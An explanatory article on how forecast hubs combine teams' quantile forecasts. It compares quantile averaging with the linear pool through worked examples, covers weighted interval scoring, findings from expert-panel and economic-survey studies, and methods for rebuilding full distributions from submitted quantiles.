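# Combining quantile forecasts from many teams: why there is no standard method and what forecast hubs do instead

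## Quantile forecasts and the two ways to average them

A forecast hub collects forecasts of the same quantities from many teams in one format, scores them, and combines them into a single forecast, called the ensemble. Most hubs serve public health. *Mixture Distributions for Probabilistic Forecasts of Disease Outbreaks* (Wadsworth, Niemi and Reich, 2023) describes one of the largest, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub. From March 2020, dozens of teams sent it weekly predictions of cases, hospitalizations and deaths, and the hub sent a combined forecast to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. By April 2022 its repository held 85 million forecasts. Other hubs have covered influenza, dengue and West Nile virus.

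*Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) traces the practice of combining forecasts back at least to 1906, when Francis Galton found that the average of 787 guesses at the weight of an ox was remarkably close to the real weight. In epidemics, an ensemble is usually steadier than any one team, though it does not always beat the best one, according to *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* (Shandross, Howerton and colleagues, 2026). Combining forecasts also avoids having to pick one team in advance, when nobody knows which will turn out best.

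Galton's guessers each gave one number, while each team in a hub gives a range of possible outcomes with probabilities attached. A hub can average these forecasts in two ways, and the results can differ a lot.

### From a distribution to a list of quantiles

The cumulative distribution function (CDF), $F(x)$, describes a probability forecast completely by giving, for each value $x$, the probability that the outcome is at or below $x$. If a team forecasts a 90% chance of at most 700 hospital admissions next week, then $F(700)=0.9$. The quantile function $F^{-1}(\theta)$ is the inverse of the CDF. It takes a probability $\theta$, called the quantile level, and returns the corresponding value, so $F^{-1}(0.9)=700$.

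A quantile forecast keeps only a few points of that curve. The hub sets the levels, and each team reports its value at each one. Shandross and colleagues give an example adapted from the US influenza hub, in which one team forecast hospital admissions in Massachusetts for the week ending 17 December 2022. Its values were 514 at level 0.25, 596 at level 0.5 (the median) and 713 at level 0.75, so the team put the chance of more than 713 admissions at one in four. The actual count was 694.

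Three quantile levels describe a forecast distribution only roughly. For deaths, the US COVID-19 hub asked for 23 levels: 0.01, 0.025, every step of 0.05 from 0.05 to 0.95, 0.975 and 0.99. For cases, it asked for seven. The 23 quantiles give a median and 11 central prediction intervals. For example, the central 90% interval runs from the 0.05 quantile to the 0.95 quantile, leaving 5% of the probability on each side.

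Quantiles avoid a problem with the format of earlier epidemic challenges, which asked teams to put probabilities on bins, or ranges of outcomes that the organisers fix in advance. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* that COVID-19 counts varied so widely across places and weeks that a sensible set of bins was hard to draw up under time pressure. Quantiles work on any scale, and they are compact. Wadsworth and colleagues count 46 numbers for 23 quantiles with their levels, whereas one influenza forecast in bins could take 262 and a forecast made of random samples could take thousands. But a list of quantiles does not fix the shape of the distribution between the reported levels, and it includes no values in the tails, beyond the 1% and 99% quantiles.

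### Horizontal and vertical averaging

Suppose $N$ teams have CDFs $F_1,\dots,F_N$, and the hub gives team $i$ a weight $w_i$, where the weights sum to 1. In the simplest case, every weight is $1/N$. In a trained ensemble, the weights depend on the teams' past scores.

Quantile averaging holds the probability level fixed and averages the teams' values:

$$F_Q^{-1}(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,F_i^{-1}(\theta)$$

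The linear pool holds the value fixed and averages the teams' probabilities:

$$F_{LP}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,F_i(x)$$

The two methods can be compared on a graph of all the teams' CDFs, with outcomes along the bottom and probability up the side. Quantile averaging takes a horizontal line at a given probability and averages the outcomes where it crosses the curves. The linear pool uses a vertical line at a given outcome and averages the heights where it meets the curves. Repeating either step for every possible line gives a complete new CDF. The linear pool is a mixture distribution, which means that an outcome can be drawn from it by picking a team at random, with probability equal to its weight, and then drawing from that team's forecast.

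Hubs that collect quantiles can average them horizontally without further processing, because every team reports at the same probability levels. To average vertically, hubs need each team's probability at the same outcome values, so they must first rebuild each team's CDF from its submitted quantiles.

Forecasts can also be combined horizontally with a median instead of a mean. Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022) study both in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*. The quantile median takes the middle of the teams' values at each level, so one extreme submission has little effect on it. The choice of direction matters mainly for means, because in most cases a vertical median gives the same curve as a horizontal one, as Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023) note in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*.

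### The same two forecasts, averaged both ways

Howerton and colleagues illustrate the difference with two normal (bell-shaped) forecasts of case numbers. Team A's forecast has mean 100 and standard deviation 10, and Team B's has mean 120 and standard deviation 5. Both teams get equal weight.

Take the horizontal direction first. At level 0.05 team A's value is 83.6 and team B's is 111.8, and the average is 97.7. At level 0.95 the values are 116.4 and 128.2, and the average is 122.3. There is a shortcut for the whole curve. Any quantile of a normal distribution equals $\mu_i+\sigma_i z_\theta$, where $\mu_i$ is the mean, $\sigma_i$ the standard deviation, and $z_\theta$ a number that depends only on the level. Averaging over the teams gives

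$$F_Q^{-1}(\theta)=\sum_i w_i\mu_i+\Big(\sum_i w_i\sigma_i\Big)z_\theta$$

which is again a normal distribution, with the average mean and the average standard deviation: 110 and 7.5. (It is the standard deviations that average, not the variances.) The same holds for any location-scale family, meaning a set of distributions that differ only by a shift and a stretch.

Now the vertical direction. At 110 cases team A's CDF stands at 0.84 and team B's at 0.02, so the pool's stands at 0.43. Done at every value, this produces a distribution with two humps, one near each team's mean. Its own mean is 110 as well, but its standard deviation is about 12.7. The variance formula shows where the extra width comes from:

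$$\sigma_{LP}^2=\sum_i w_i\sigma_i^2+\sum_i w_i(\mu_i-\mu_{LP})^2$$

The first term is the average of the teams' own variances, $(100+25)/2=62.5$. The second is the variance between their means, $(10^2+10^2)/2=100$. The linear pool's variance is the sum, 162.5, while the quantile average's is $7.5^2=56.25$. Of the 106.25 difference, 100 comes from the teams' disagreement about the centre, which quantile averaging removes, and 6.25 comes from their disagreement about the width. The quantile average can never have a larger variance than the linear pool of the same forecasts.

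| | Team A | Team B | Quantile average | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 100 | 120 | 110 | 110 |
| Standard deviation | 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 12.7 |
| 90% interval | 84 to 116 | 112 to 128 | 98 to 122 | 87 to 127 |
| Chance of 105 to 115 cases | 24% | 16% | 50% | 20% |
| Chance of more than 125 cases | 0.6% | 16% | 2% | 8% |

The fourth row is odd because the quantile average puts half its probability between 105 and 115, a range neither team thought at all likely. Whether that is sensible depends on why the teams disagree.

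### Error around one truth, or rival futures

Suppose both teams are estimating the same correct distribution, and each misses its centre because of bad luck with data or small modelling choices. One forecast is too low and the other too high, so the best guess is a value in between. The distance between the forecasts is noise, and averaging quantiles cancels it. Now suppose team A assumes a new variant will fade and team B assumes it will spread. One team is roughly right and the other is wrong, so there is no reason to prefer a value in between. The distance between their forecasts reflects real uncertainty about the future, and the linear pool keeps it.

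Howerton and colleagues tested this reasoning on a simulated outbreak in a population of 1,000, using four models with different assumed transmission rates. In one version, two of the models also assumed that immunity wanes, so people can catch the disease again, and the other two assumed that it lasts. Total cases over a year then had two plausible ranges, roughly 500 to 1,000 if the outbreak died out after one wave and 1,500 to 2,000 if the disease kept circulating. The linear pool kept both ranges, but the quantile average moved the upper one down to between 1,000 and 1,500. The linear pool scored better on 84% of the simulated outcomes.

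Waning immunity hardly affects the first wave, so the models' forecasts of the size of the weekly peak differed mainly because of their guesses at the transmission rate. For this target, by contrast, the quantile average scored better on 54% of outcomes, and on 71% when the true rate was the mean of the four guesses. These percentages depend heavily on the set-up, since the researchers simulated the true outcomes with the same family of models that made the forecasts. The exercise does show that the better way to average the same group of models can depend on the target.

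A hospital that runs short above 125 cases would plan for a 2% risk under the quantile average and an 8% risk under the linear pool. The linear pool overstates the chance of extremes when forecasts differ only by noise, and may prompt unnecessary drastic measures. The quantile average understates that chance when forecasts describe rival futures. In practice, teams disagree for both reasons, and a hub often cannot see enough of their models to tell how much each reason contributes.

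### How to score a quantile forecast

Forecasters judge probability forecasts by their calibration and sharpness. Calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so outcomes should fall below the 0.9 quantile about 90% of the time. Sharpness is how narrow the distribution is, and forecasters usually aim to be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated. A simple check on calibration is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside a stated interval. A good 80% interval has coverage near 80%.

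Coverage alone is not enough to rank forecasts, since anyone can reach 100% with very wide intervals. The model with coverage closer to the target is not always better, either. Bracher and colleagues compared two models from the 2016/17 US influenza season whose 80% intervals covered 88% and 100% of outcomes. Both sets of intervals were too wide by this measure, and they were about equally wide. The model with 100% coverage still had the better overall score because it received smaller penalties for misses.

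That overall score was the weighted interval score (WIS). Its building block is the pinball loss, which scores one reported value $q$ at level $\tau$ once the outcome $y$ is known:

$$L_\tau(q,y)=\begin{cases}\tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y\ge q\\(1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y<q\end{cases}$$

At level 0.95, the penalty is 0.95 for an outcome one unit above the reported value and 0.05 for an outcome one unit below it. Because of this asymmetry, a team minimizes its expected loss by reporting the value it believes the outcome has a 95% chance of not exceeding. A score that makes honest reporting the best strategy is called proper.

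*Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* (2023) uses a decision problem to give the lopsidedness a practical meaning. If preparing one hospital bed costs $C$ and lacking one that a patient needs costs $L$, the best number of beds to prepare is the quantile at level $1-C/L$. When a missing bed costs twenty times as much as a prepared one, that is the 0.95 quantile.

WIS is twice the average pinball loss over the $K$ reported levels:

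$$\text{WIS}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}2\,L_{\tau_k}(q_k,y)$$

WIS has the same units as the data, such as cases or deaths, and lower scores are better. If a forecast gives only a median, its WIS equals the absolute error.

To score one by hand, take the quantile average from the example above, rounded, at three levels: 98 at 0.05, 110 at 0.5 and 122 at 0.95. Suppose 125 cases occur. The three losses are

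- $0.05\times(125-98)=1.35$
- $0.5\times(125-110)=7.5$
- $0.95\times(125-122)=2.85$

They add up to 11.7, and twice that divided by three gives a WIS of 7.8. Bracher and colleagues show that the same total splits into a penalty for the width of the intervals and penalties for missing the outcome. Here, 0.8 comes from the width of the 90% interval, 2.0 from the outcome lying above it, and 5.0 from the error of the median. The linear pool, with 87, 113 and 127 at the same levels, has a lower score of 5.3 because its interval contains 125 and its median is closer. If there had been 110 cases, the quantile average would have scored 0.8 and the linear pool 2.3. A single outcome can't show which method is better, so hubs average scores over many weeks and places.

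WIS approximates an older measure, the continuous ranked probability score, which needs the complete CDF. The logarithmic score needs the probability that the forecast gave to the exact outcome, which a list of quantiles does not supply. WIS and the logarithmic score can rank forecasts differently. Bracher and colleagues compare a broad forecast with mean 60 and a sharper one with mean 80 when the outcome is 190. The logarithmic score favours the broad forecast because it gave 190 a slightly higher probability. WIS favours the sharper forecast because its quantiles lie nearer to 190. The sharper forecast has a WIS of 88.9 and the broad one 105.3 (lower is better), according to *Correction* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2022), which replaced the original figures. The WIS ranking is arguably more useful for someone planning hospital beds, as the sharper forecast would have led to more preparation.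 If a single badly misjudged forecast would do great harm, there is a stronger case for the logarithmic score.

Teams skip weeks and places, so their average scores are not directly comparable. Relative WIS compares each pair of models on the forecasts they share, averages the ratios of their scores, and scales the result so that a simple baseline scores 1. A model that scores below 1 did better than the baseline. In the US COVID-19 hub, the baseline carried the latest count forward with growing uncertainty. *EpiFlow* (2026), a paper on a framework for forecasting disease from wastewater data, still calls WIS the de facto standard in epidemic forecasting.

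### Where quantile averaging came from

The horizontal average is much older than forecast hubs. It dates back to 1912, when the biologist Stella Vincent used a version of it in a study of how white rats use their whiskers. NFIDD's *Forecast ensembles*, a lesson from a course on epidemic forecasting, still teaches it as the "Vincent average", and psychologists also call it Vincentization. Roger Ratcliff formally described it in 1979 as a way to summarise response times, which measure how long people take to react in an experiment.

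Psychologists wanted to average quantiles because vertical averages can misrepresent everyone in the sample. The Psychonomic Society's *On being SMARTer than Vincent* gives the example of five people whose error rates rise equally steeply as problems get harder, but start rising at different difficulties. Averaging their error rates at each difficulty produces a gentler slope than any of them has, while averaging the difficulties at which they reach 10%, 30% or 50% errors recovers the steep curve they share. Similarly, pooling everyone's response times blurs the shape of the individual distributions, but averaging their quantiles can preserve it.

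*Vincentization Revisited* (Genest, 1992) characterized the method and its consequences in statistical theory, starting from the property seen in the two-normal example: if all the component distributions have the same form up to shift and stretch, so does their average. This is not guaranteed outside such families, and psychologists have grown wary of the method. The textbook chapter *Combining Information from Multiple Participants* recommends it where shape matters, but repeats Rouder and Speckman's 2004 warning against using it by default, because for some response-time distributions the resulting estimates do not converge to the true values as data accumulate. A Psychonomic Society article goes further and says the apparent advantage may be "largely illusory".

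The psychologists also had a different purpose from a hub's, since they wanted to describe a typical participant and average away the differences between people. A hub's forecast should express the right amount of uncertainty about one future event, and differences between teams may be part of that uncertainty.

### What researchers have not settled

Researchers have studied forecast combination for more than fifty years, but little of that work applies to the quantile forecasts that hubs receive. Ray and colleagues observe that earlier work mostly combined probability densities or probabilities of discrete outcomes, and much less often sets of quantiles. Wadsworth and colleagues say that methods for scoring quantile forecasts and building ensembles from them are limited. They propose that teams submit mixtures of standard distributions instead, which would include the tails and allow the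 usual density methods. In January 2026, Shandross and colleagues still found "no clear consensus on which is best" among the many ways to build an ensemble.

Hubs still have a workable method. Averaging 23 columns of numbers takes one line of code, and so does taking their median. The NFIDD course has students do both with four simple influenza models. Over the 2017/18 season, the median ensemble had a WIS of 0.37 and the mean ensemble 0.40. Both were worse than the best single model, at 0.30, and better than the other three, which ranged from 0.44 to 0.64. The mean did worse partly because one model diverged from the others around the seasonal peak and pulled the average down with it. This was a classroom exercise on a single season, so it isn't enough evidence to prefer medians.

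There is no agreement on which simple method to use, and a hub can end up with one almost by accident. Shandross and colleagues describe a software package, hubEnsembles, with a function that by default takes the mean of whatever the teams submitted. It returns a quantile average if they submitted quantiles and a linear pool if they submitted probabilities for bins. Changing the submission format therefore changes how the forecasts are combined and how disagreement between teams is treated, even if nobody at the hub intended either change.

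## Expert panels and economic surveys: when each average does better

Economists and decision analysts had to choose between the two averages before forecast hubs did, because their expert panels stated uncertainty as distributions or intervals. The best-known panel is the Survey of Professional Forecasters, run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. The bank combines the economists' distributions with a linear pool, and the European Central Bank does much the same with its own survey, as Knüppel and Krüger (2021) note in *Forecast Uncertainty, Disagreement, and the Linear Pool*.

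Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013) questioned that default in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* They compared equally weighted averages of probabilities and of quantiles, and found that the pattern in the two-normal example holds generally, with equal means and a sharper quantile average. The quantile average also did better on the survey's forecasts of GDP growth and inflation. One would expect this where the linear pool was underconfident (too wide), because a narrower forecast fits the data better. But the quantile average also did better where the pool was overconfident, even though one would expect an even narrower forecast to do worse there. They say this can happen because of the quantile average's shape.

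Either average is a safer choice than an expert picked at random. Suppose two experts put their 0.9 quantile for growth at 3% and 5%, and growth turns out to be 4%. Their pinball losses are 0.9 and 0.1, an average of 0.5, while the averaged quantile of 4% has a loss of zero. If growth is 6%, the experts' losses are 2.7 and 0.9, and the averaged quantile's loss is 1.8, the same as their average. Quantile averaging therefore beats the experts' average loss when the outcome falls between their values, and never does worse than it. The linear pool has the same guarantee under the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), the full-distribution score that WIS approximates. Which of the two averages is better depends mostly on how well calibrated the experts are.

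### Why a pool of calibrated forecasts is too wide

The probability integral transform (PIT) value of a forecast is the expert's CDF evaluated at the outcome. If the expert gave a 90% chance of growth of at most 3%, and growth was exactly 3%, the PIT value is 0.9. Over many forecasts, a calibrated expert's PIT values spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives them a variance of 1/12, or about 0.083.

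The linear pool averages CDFs, so its PIT value is just the average of the experts' values:

$$Z_{LP}=\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i Z_i$$

Averages are less extreme than the things they average. For two calibrated experts with equal weights, whose PIT values have correlation $r$, the variance of the pool's value is

$$\operatorname{Var}(Z_{LP})=\frac{1}{12}\cdot\frac{1+r}{2}$$

With $r=0.5$, the variance of the pool's PIT values is 0.0625. The values bunch around the middle, which means that outcomes land in the centre of the pool's distribution too often and in its tails too rarely, so its intervals are too wide. This happens unless $r=1$, when the two experts are in effect giving the same forecast.

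Hora (2004) showed that a mixture of two different calibrated densities cannot be calibrated. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved the matching result for yes-or-no events in *Combining probability forecasts*. In *Combining predictive distributions*, Gneiting and Ranjan (2013) extended the result to any number of forecasts of a numerical quantity and showed that the mixture is always too wide.

An example from Knüppel and Krüger shows how this result can arise even when every expert is right about their own uncertainty. The outcome is $Y=X_1+X_2+U$, where expert 1 sees only $X_1$, expert 2 sees only $X_2$, and nobody sees $U$. The three parts are independent and normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Expert 1's correct forecast is then a normal distribution centred on $X_1$ with variance 2, because two parts remain unknown. Expert 2's is centred on $X_2$ with the same variance. The average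 of their centres misses the outcome by $(X_1+X_2)/2+U$, an error with a variance of only 1.5. Together the experts know more than either does alone, so the combined forecast should be narrower than theirs. The linear pool is instead wider, with an average variance of 2.5, because it adds the experts' disagreement about the centre, 0.5 on average, to their own variance of 2.

Disagreement both lowers the error of the shared centre from 2 to 1.5 and raises the pool's variance from 2 to 2.5. Knüppel and Krüger prove that, in general, if each expert's variance is right on average, the pool's variance is too large by twice the expected disagreement. In the example, the quantile average has variance 2, so it is also too wide, but by half as much.

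### What overconfidence changes

All of this assumes that the experts know how uncertain they are. Suppose instead that each expert in the example forgets about the part only the other can see and states a variance of 1, or is even more overconfident and states 0.5. The outcomes and the experts' centres stay the same. The table gives the resulting coverage of 90% intervals and the expected CRPS (lower is better).

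| Variance each expert states | 2 (correct) | 1 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, single expert | 90% | 76% | 59% |
| Coverage, quantile average | 94% | 82% | 66% |
| Coverage, linear pool | 96% | 88% | 77% |
| CRPS, quantile average | 0.695 | 0.697 | 0.729 |
| CRPS, linear pool | 0.708 | 0.701 | 0.717 |

The quantile average is better on both counts when the experts are correct, but the linear pool is better on both when they are severely overconfident, because its extra width makes up for some of the uncertainty they left out.

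In the middle column, the pool's coverage is nearly right and the quantile average's is clearly too low, yet the quantile average has a marginally better score. The pool has the right width on average, but it is narrow when the two experts agree and wide when they don't, and in this example their disagreement doesn't predict the size of the error. So mild overconfidence is not enough to make the pool the better choice under a score like WIS, which fits what Lichtendahl and colleagues found in the survey. Coverage and score can rank the two methods differently, so a hub has to decide which to prioritize.

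*Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022), which examines how overconfident real experts are, gives the strongest evidence against quantile averaging. It uses 49 expert-panel studies conducted since 2006, on subjects from ice sheets to invasive fish. Besides the questions of real interest, the 530 experts answered 580 questions from their own fields to which the true values were known, typically giving 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. Cooke tested whether the true values fell between each expert's quantiles about as often as they should, and only 26% of the experts passed at the 5% significance level.

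Averaging the quantiles with equal weights produced a combined expert that failed the test in 28 of the 49 studies, and in 15 of those it failed even at the 0.1% level. The equally weighted linear pool failed in two. Quantile averaging also gave less accurate medians, with a typical relative error of 0.63, compared with 0.43 for the pool. These two figures are geometric means, because a few very large misses dominate the arithmetic mean.

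The test behind these lopsided numbers is easier to pass with wide forecasts, because each study had only 7 to 21 test questions. With ten questions, a perfectly calibrated expert's 90% intervals would contain all ten answers about 35% of the time, so a pool whose intervals are far too wide can contain every answer and still pass. Passing is therefore weak evidence that the pool is calibrated, but failing at 0.1% is strong evidence that the quantile average is not. Cooke also measured how informative the forecasts were, and the quantile average scored about twice as high as the pool (1.03 against 0.49). On his overall score, the product of accuracy and informativeness, the two averages were almost equal, at 0.14 and 0.15. Weighting the experts by accuracy and informativeness raised the score to 0.55, but those weights had the advantage of being fitted to the same questions.

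Two studies in the data show how hard it can be to choose a method in advance. The quantile average passed in a study of IQ and earnings, with a p-value of 0.45, but failed in a study of oil, with a p-value of about 2 in 10 billion. The linear pool's p-value in the oil study was 0.88. The experts in both studies gave intervals that were about equally informative, and in both some intervals did not overlap. The results differed because of where the true values fell. Across the 49 studies, neither the number of experts nor the number of questions predicted failure well, so an analyst could have foreseen the failure only from a record of past outcomes.

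### Experts who are biased

Overconfident experts make their forecasts too narrow, but experts can also get the centre wrong. *Quantile aggregation of density forecasts* (Busetti, Bank of Italy, 2014; journal version 2017) examines this case by comparing quantile averaging with the linear pool and the logarithmic pool, which averages the logarithms of the experts' densities and concentrates on the region where they agree. The methods differed most when individual forecasts were biased, and quantile averaging then seemed preferable overall. In simulations, its behaviour fell between that of the two pools, and it was particularly useful when the forecasts had very different centres. The choice of weights also mattered. Busetti illustrated the methods with forecasts of Italian GDP.

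For example, suppose growth follows a normal distribution with mean 2% and standard deviation 1 percentage point. One expert centres the same distribution on 0% and the other centres it on 4%. Quantile averaging recovers the true distribution exactly, while the linear pool has humps at 0% and 4% and a standard deviation of 2.2 points. If both experts centre their forecasts on 4%, the two averages are identical and equally wrong, so quantile averaging only helps when the experts' biases differ and roughly cancel.

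Busetti therefore recommends the method when experts' distributions barely overlap, which is when Cooke thinks it most dangerous because the loss of variance can be severe. The disagreement depends on whether the truth tends to lie between the experts' estimates. It does in Busetti's favourable case, but often did not in Cooke's oil study. The simulated outbreak of Howerton and colleagues illustrates the same distinction, between forecasts that err around one truth and forecasts that describe different possible futures.

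Cooke does endorse quantile averaging for one purpose, interpolating between different quantities. Suppose experts have given distributions for the width of a pollutant plume 10 km and 20 km downwind, and an analyst wants the distribution at 15 km. Pooling the two distributions could give more uncertainty at 15 km than at 20 km, which makes no sense when uncertainty grows with distance. Averaging their quantiles gives a reasonable answer. Because the two distributions describe different quantities, the distance between their centres is not uncertainty about either.

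### Repairing the pool with past data

A forecaster who keeps the linear pool can correct its width afterwards. Ranjan and Gneiting proposed the beta-transformed linear pool, which passes the pool's probabilities through one more curve:

$$G(x)=B_{\alpha,\beta}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i F_i(x)\Big)$$

Here $B_{\alpha,\beta}$ is the CDF of a beta distribution, a flexible family on the interval from 0 to 1. Setting $\alpha=\beta=1$ leaves the pool unchanged. With both at 1.5, a pool probability of 0.10 becomes 0.05 and one of 0.90 becomes 0.95, so the pool's 80% interval becomes the 90% interval and the forecast is narrower. Values below 1 widen the forecast, and unequal values shift it to one side.

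Gneiting and Ranjan tried this on temperature forecasts for Seattle-Tacoma Airport. They built eight forecasts of the maximum temperature two days ahead, each from a different weather centre's data, then fitted the combination on 500 days and tested it on 559 later ones. The individual forecasts were already slightly too wide, with PIT variances between 0.067 and 0.074 against an ideal of 0.083. Linear pooling lowered the variance to 0.057, and the beta transform, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both fitted at 1.47, raised it to 0.072. On the logarithmic score, where higher is better, the best single forecast scored −2.04, the linear pool −2.01 and the transformed pool −1.96. The linear pool beat all eight of its components despite being badly calibrated, which helps to explain why it has remained so popular.

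Hubs that collect quantiles can't apply this repair directly because, like the plain linear pool, it needs full CDFs. Gneiting and Ranjan also prefer to fit it by maximizing the logarithmic score, which again requires more than a list of quantiles. In *Combining quantile forecasts and predictive distributions of streamflows*, Bogner, Liechti and Zappa (2017) applied the method to river-flow forecasts for Zurich. Some of these forecasts consisted of nine quantiles, so they first had to fit a log-normal distribution to each set. The corrected forecast therefore depends partly on that assumed shape.

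The other problem is that the weights, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ all have to be estimated from past forecasts and outcomes, and a new epidemic has none. Even a long record helps only while the errors stay similar. In *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*, Wu and Griffin (2026) point out that a curve fitted once corrects the average error over the sample, which may be the wrong correction for the current period. They instead update the curve after each outcome. On nine exchange rates and US inflation, this generally improved calibration, but accuracy improved most clearly where the original forecasts had been badly calibrated. Recalibration can do little for a pool that is already nearly calibrated, and a poorly chosen curve can make it worse.

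Knüppel and Krüger propose a fix that requires no fitted curve, the centered linear pool. It moves every expert's distribution to the shared mean before pooling, which removes the disagreement term from the variance. It did better than the ordinary pool in their simulations and on inflation forecasts. It matches quantile averaging for normal forecasts of equal width, and it carries the same risk if the experts are overconfident.

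### From intervals to a single number

Surveys often ask for only a couple of quantiles. In 2018, the Duke CFO survey asked finance chiefs for a "worst case" for GDP growth, with a one-in-ten chance that growth would be lower, and a "best case", with a one-in-ten chance that it would be higher. Together, the two answers make an 80% interval. In *Robust Aggregation of Quantile Statistics*, Song, Wang and Kong (2026) ask how to turn several such intervals into one point forecast, and how wide the intervals should be.

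They assume an outcome between 0 and 1 and $n$ experts who each have some private information and honestly report a central interval with coverage $\alpha$. Whoever combines the reports does not know how the experts' information overlaps. A combination rule's regret is its expected squared error minus that of an ideal forecaster who has all the experts' information. They look for the rule with the smallest worst-case regret.

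Without further assumptions, no method does better than ignoring the experts and always answering 1/2. Suppose two experts each see one coin toss, and the outcome is 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match. The two coins together determine the outcome, but neither expert alone knows anything about it, so their reports are useless. Song and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming weak substitutes, which means that an expert's information is never worth more when more of the other experts' information is already known.

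Under that condition, the best rule takes the average $\bar c$ of the interval midpoints and pulls it towards the middle of the range:

$$f=\tfrac12+\eta\,(\bar c-\tfrac12)$$

The weight $\eta$ depends only on $n$ and $\alpha$. It drops to zero once $\alpha\ge 1/\sqrt n$, and then no rule has a better worst-case guarantee than always guessing 1/2. This threshold is 71% for two experts, 50% for four, and 20% for 25, so the Duke survey's 80% intervals are above it for any panel. With four experts, the best coverage to ask for is about 27%, which only reduces the worst-case regret to 0.21, compared with 0.25 for the constant guess.

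Wide intervals do so badly because the worst cases involve yes-or-no outcomes, coded as 1 or 0. An expert who thinks an event 30% likely and one who thinks it 70% likely both report an 80% interval from 0 to 1, so the midpoint is 1/2 for both and their disagreement is lost. Very narrow intervals lose different information, since experts who think the event 60% and 95% likely both report 1. Epidemic forecasts are rarely like this. Two bell-shaped forecasts centred on 100 and 120 cases have intervals with midpoints of 100 and 120, whether the coverage is 80% or any other level.

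The theorem therefore gives a hub no reason to discard its wide intervals, and it does not show whether quantile averaging or the linear pool is better. It covers rules that produce one number judged by squared error, while a hub needs a whole distribution that scores well under WIS. It also assumes a known range with a meaningful middle, which case counts lack, and one interval per expert, while hubs usually collect several from each team. A guarantee for the worst possible arrangement of information is weak evidence of how a rule performs in ordinary ones, and Song and colleagues have not yet tested their rules on data. Their analysis is more useful to someone designing a survey, because the levels a panel reports limit what any later rule can recover.

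## Rebuilding a full distribution from a list of quantiles

A hub that wants a linear pool of quantile forecasts must first rebuild each team's CDF, but more than one CDF fits the submitted quantiles.

### Two teams, three quantiles each

Suppose two equally weighted teams forecast next week's cases at three quantile levels. The last column assumes that each team's CDF is linear between the points it reported.

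| Level | Team A | Team B | Quantile average | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 110 | 95 | 80 to 85 |
| 50% | 100 | 150 | 125 | 125 |
| 90% | 140 | 240 | 190 | 217.5 to 240 |

At the 90% level the quantile average is simply $(140+240)/2=190$. The pool's 90% quantile is the value $x$ at which the two CDFs average 0.9, so that

$$F_A(x)+F_B(x)=1.8$$

At 140 cases, team A's CDF is 0.9 and team B's is about 0.4, so their average is about 0.65. The combined 0.9 quantile must therefore lie above 140, where team A reported nothing and the hub knows only that $F_A$ is between 0.9 and 1. If team A's last 10% of probability sits just above 140, then $F_A$ is already 1 and team B's CDF only has to reach 0.8, which happens at 217.5 cases. If that 10% lies above 240 instead, team B's CDF has to reach 0.9, which happens at 240. Team A's submission is consistent with both results.

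The straight lines are an assumption too. Team B reported only that 40% of its probability lies between 150 and 240. If most of that 40% lay just above 150, the pool's 90% quantile could be barely more than 150.

Reporting more levels reduces this uncertainty. With the US hub's 23 levels, team A would also report its 99% quantile. If that were below 217.5, $F_A$ would lie between 0.99 and 1 in the range that matters, and the uncertainty about the pooled value would fall from 22.5 cases to about 2. A pooled quantile also can't exceed the highest value that any team reported at the same level, because at that value every team's CDF has already reached the level. A bad guess about team A's tail can therefore change the pooled 90% quantile, but can't push it above 240. This limit wouldn't apply to a 99.9% quantile, because no team reported one.

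### Splines, tails and samples

In practice, hubs use software to estimate the rest of the distribution. The hubEnsembles package computes a linear pool of quantiles in three steps. For the first two, it uses *distfromq* (Ray and Gerding, 2024), a package that reconstructs a distribution from a set of its quantiles.

The first step estimates each team's CDF. Between the reported quantiles, the software draws a monotone cubic spline, a smooth curve that passes through every reported point and never slopes downwards. Beyond the outermost quantiles it attaches a tail from a family that the user picks: normal (the default), lognormal or Cauchy. It fits each tail to the two most extreme quantiles on that side. If these are $q_{K-1}$ and $q_K$, and the standard form of the chosen family has the values $z_{K-1}$ and $z_K$ at the same levels, the scale and location of the upper tail are

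$$b=\frac{q_K-q_{K-1}}{z_K-z_{K-1}},\qquad a=q_K-b\,z_K$$

For a lognormal tail, the software does the same with the logarithms of the quantiles.

Team A's two highest quantiles are 100 and 140, so its normal tail has mean 100 and standard deviation 31.2. That leaves a chance of less than 1 in 10,000 of more than 217.5 cases, and with straight lines for team B the pooled 90% quantile comes out at 217.5. A lognormal tail gives 217.8. A Cauchy tail, which is much heavier, gives 224.9. (A spline would bend team B's curve between its points and shift all three figures.)

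The choice of tail family matters much more further out in the tails. The *distfromq* documentation takes nine quantiles, from 10% to 90%, of a lognormal distribution with parameters 4 and 0.5, and rebuilds the distribution with each tail family. By the formulas above, the lognormal tail recovers the true 99% quantile of 175, while the normal tail puts it at 152 and the Cauchy tail at 449. The normal and Cauchy versions also give some probability to negative values, which are impossible for a count of patients.

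Small counts need separate treatment because a team may report the same number at several levels. If a forecast has the value 3 at every level from 0.3 to 0.7, the software assigns a probability of 0.4 to exactly 3, and the CDF jumps by 0.4 there. Similarly, with a lognormal tail, if the 20% quantile of a forecast for a small state is zero admissions, the software assigns a 20% chance to exactly zero.

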